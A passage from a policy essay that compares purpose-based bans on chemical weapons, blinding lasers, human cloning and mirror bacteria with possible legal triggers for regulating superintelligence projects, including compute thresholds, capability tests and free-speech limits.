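Defining a weapon by its purpose can also make a law too broad. The American chemical weapons statute covers almost any toxic chemical held for a non-peaceful purpose. Prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn on the woman's thumb. The Supreme Court rejected this use of the law in 2014. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that, on the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning a goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon.

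Export controls extend the idea to suppliers. Governments list sensitive goods that need an export licence, but a weapons programme also needs pumps, valves and machine tools, which are too common to list. Catch-all controls, which the United States adopted in the early 1990s and the European Union soon after, require a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows that the buyer intends them for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Officials can also impose the requirement by warning the exporter of the danger.

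American guidance tells sellers to watch for warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. Sellers do not have to ask whether the buyer's weapon would work. A similar rule for AI chips could require suppliers to report a customer known to be building superintelligence. But such a rule would work best for unusual customers, because an order for 50,000 chips looks normal from a company that runs chatbots.

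### Blinding lasers and human cloning

In October 1995 states agreed on a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had used such a weapon widely, but nobody doubted that it would work. China was already advertising a portable one, and the United States cancelled a laser programme that month. The protocol bans using or transferring blinding lasers but not developing them, and it allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily. There have been allegations of violations but no confirmed use in war.

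Britain's ban on human cloning was a more direct response to an announcement. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the country's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, had been announcing plans to clone a human, and ministers feared he would come to Britain to do it. Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act by 4 December, less than three weeks after the ruling.

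The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Antinori's announcement persuaded Parliament to act, but the offence was a physical step that a court could verify, so prosecutors would not have had to prove that anyone intended to produce a cloned baby. Because that step comes after the embryo is created, scientists could still clone embryos for medical research.

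Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby has been born. Antinori claimed in 2002 that women were carrying cloned babies, and a company linked to the Raelian sect announced a birth that December, but neither produced evidence. The British law explains only part of this, because the United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning and nobody has produced a cloned baby there either. People also have other reasons not to try, since most cloned animals die before birth or soon after, and infertile couples have better options.

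### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a closer parallel to superintelligence, because nobody has made one but some scientists have wanted to. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), immune systems and natural predators might not recognise it, most antibiotics would probably fail, and it could spread like an invasive species.

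Scientists wanted to make a mirror cell partly because it might produce mirror-image proteins in bulk. These proteins make promising drugs because the body is slow to break them down. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zimmer (2024) that making a mirror cell would have created "a second tree of life". She was later first author of a warning against making one, which 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024. Several of them had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal.

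A group of scientists recommended against permitting research "with the goal of creating mirror bacteria", the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported, but wanted research on useful mirror molecules to continue. They were therefore asking for a restriction based on purpose, although they thought the capability was at least a decade away.

Other institutions responded over the next two years. Several American funders refused to fund the creation of mirror life, but Britain's main public research funder only added the topic to its guidance on misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. A UNESCO committee called for a global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers called the risks extraordinarily high, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

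The strongest government action is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026). It bars federal funding for research on biological agents that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain dangerous results, so a project can lose funding for its aim alone. A footnote makes clear that the policy covers creating mirror organisms. A scientist who fails to report unexpected dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

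Purely computational work remains mostly exempt, and institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. As of September 2026, no country had passed a law against creating mirror life. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous research, thought the American policy as a whole might prove too lenient or too strict.

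Scientists also disagree about the evidence. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some researchers questioned calling for moratoriums so long before mirror life had been shown to be feasible. Participants in a September 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), said important evidence about the threat was missing, including how quickly immune systems would respond to a mirror cell and whether it could compete with natural cells for food. Nobody can fully settle these questions without making the organism, but experiments with mirror molecules could answer parts of them.

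Deciding where to stop research is also difficult. Some scientists would ban the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. It could help manufacture drugs but might also be a big step towards a cell that copies itself. Others at the workshop expected many technical obstacles to remain even after someone built one of these ribosomes. Superintelligence poses the same problem, since the AI systems that might lead to it already have ordinary uses.

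In the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject waiting for a demonstration because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They expect few reliable warning signs, so they have little confidence in rules that adapt as evidence arrives. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and to work with China on collective restraint.

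The Straits Times article instead recommends increasing scrutiny as researchers combine abilities that bring a mirror organism closer. Governments could do this and also permanently ban the final step, making a mirror cell, in advance. Scientists would know that this step was forbidden, and regulators could adjust the rules for ribosomes as they learned more.

### Whether anyone wanted to break the bans

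| Rule | Has it held? | Who had strong reasons to break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No, the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years | States that thought rivals were cheating or wanted a military advantage |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Apparently, in war | Few armies, since dazzling lasers and ordinary weapons were still legal |
| Human cloning in Britain, 2001 | Yes | Hardly anyone except publicity seekers |
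| Federal funding of mirror organisms, 2026 | Too early to tell | Few people so far, though a state might want a weapon |

Four rules can't establish a general law, but the clearest failure involved the technology that a powerful state most wanted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly notes that nuclear weapons gave their owners strategic advantages, whereas mirror bacteria appear to have no substantial benefits. WHO points out that chemical methods could probably supply the mirror molecules that medicine needs.

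Superintelligence is much more tempting than human cloning because companies expect enormous profits from it and governments fear that a rival will get it first. A ban would therefore need far more inspection and enforcement than the British cloning law, and the fact that nobody has cloned a baby is weak evidence that it would work. The cloning and mirror-life rules were also easier to adopt because hardly anyone earned a living from the forbidden product. AI already has a huge industry, and further delay will probably make a ban harder to pass.

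### Three triggers for an AI law

A legislature could apply an AI law to projects that declare a certain aim, use a certain amount of computing power, or produce models that pass a certain test. Each trigger would cover a different set of projects.

| Project | Declared aim | Computing power | Tested ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up with eleven employees announces that it will build superintelligence | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
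| A large company trains an enormous model and says it wants a better chatbot | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the finished model passes the test |
| A small team finds a much more efficient method and tells nobody | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if somebody tests the model |

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses versions of all three. It mainly defines frontier AI as highly capable, general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. This definition ties the rules to the harm, but officials would have to estimate how dangerous a model might be before they knew whether the rules applied to it.

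Some of the paper's contributors preferred to define frontier development as work that "aims to develop novel and broad AI capabilities". Officials could then identify the work without first deciding whether it is dangerous. The definition would still need a measurable test, and the paper suggests checking whether a model uses more training computation than those already deployed. These contributors did not propose relying on what companies said about themselves.

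Computing power has practical advantages as a trigger. Companies plan their training runs carefully, so they know beforehand whether they will cross a limit. The paper's example limit, 10^26 operations, would have cost around $100 million or more to reach in 2023, so a company that crossed it could also afford to comply with the rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the limit by a formula as training methods improve, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. But developers could evade the limit by taking a published model trained just below it and training that model further.

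Tested ability is the measure closest to what people fear, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Officials could instead compare a planned model with the most capable one they have already found safe. This comparison may be misleading because a new algorithm or better data could make a smaller model more dangerous. Regulators might also keep adding to the list of abilities they regulate, so the paper suggests that legislators specify what officials must consider.

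The three triggers work better together. A law could use computing power to decide who must register, as SB 53 partly does, and a model's tested abilities to decide who must stop. It could use the company's stated aim to resolve doubtful cases. For example, a company might normally have to explain its plans if it trains a model with 10^26 operations, but the threshold could drop to 10^25 if its business plan is to build superintelligence.

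### Companies that change their words

If a law applies only to companies that use a certain word, they will stop using it. American supplement makers already do something like this. A pill sold to "prevent flu" is legally a drug and needs approval, but the same pill can usually be sold without approval if it is labeled only as a way to "support immune health".

Officials can even encourage exporters to change the purpose they state. In the late 1980s the British company Matrix Churchill sold Iraq machine tools that could make weapons. The trial of three of its executives collapsed in 1992 after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, admitted that he had advised exporters to emphasise peaceful uses when they applied for licences.

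The words can also change for reasons unrelated to any law. In September 2026 the White House said that Xi Jinping had agreed to Trump's renaming of AI as "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A company might now use the term only because its government does.

Supporters of aim-based rules reply that a company cannot hide its purpose from everyone it needs. It has to tell engineers what they will be working on and persuade investors to pay for it. Contracts can also reveal an aim. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI, because some of their contract terms depended on that declaration.

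The reply is good but incomplete, since companies can train their staff to write less down. In 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had taught its employees to avoid creating damaging evidence about competition. He still ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly because of its contracts and very large market share. A company can reword a memo more easily than it can disguise its conduct, but an AI company's purchases and hiring may be consistent with several aims.

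Companies will conceal more when disclosure costs them more, so severe penalties for a stated aim could encourage concealment, much as air strikes encourage states to build underground. Suppose that announcing a superintelligence project brings in an extra $10 million of investment. A company will probably still announce the project if it then has to file reports that cost $200,000. But if the announcement means losing a $50 million product, the company will describe the project as something else, and officials will lose an early sign of what it is doing.

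### What free speech allows

American courts would probably strike down a law that made it a crime just to announce a plan to build superintelligence. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may not punish people even for advocating illegal violence unless they intend to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. It may punish genuine threats, so a weapons statute can cover someone who threatens to release anthrax. But an executive who warns that his product might end civilisation is not making such a threat.

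Courts distinguish between using a statement as evidence and punishing the statement itself. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use what people say to prove their motive or intent. A federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to supplements in 2004, letting the government infer from a seller's claims that a product was meant to be a drug. But in 2012 another appeals court overturned the conviction of a salesman who had promoted a drug for unapproved uses, because it concluded that prosecutors had targeted the speech itself.

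Requiring registration because of an announcement alone would be legally risky, even if the paperwork was light, because a court might see it as a burden on speech. Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring registration for conduct, such as training a large model, and treating announcements as evidence of its purpose. European law gives governments more room, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression that are necessary for public safety and proportionate.

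These limits protect critics and enthusiasts as well as companies. A philosopher could still argue that humanity should build superintelligence, and a biologist could still explain why she would like to see a mirror cell. But if either later started building the technology in a country where that was illegal, prosecutors could use those arguments as evidence at trial.
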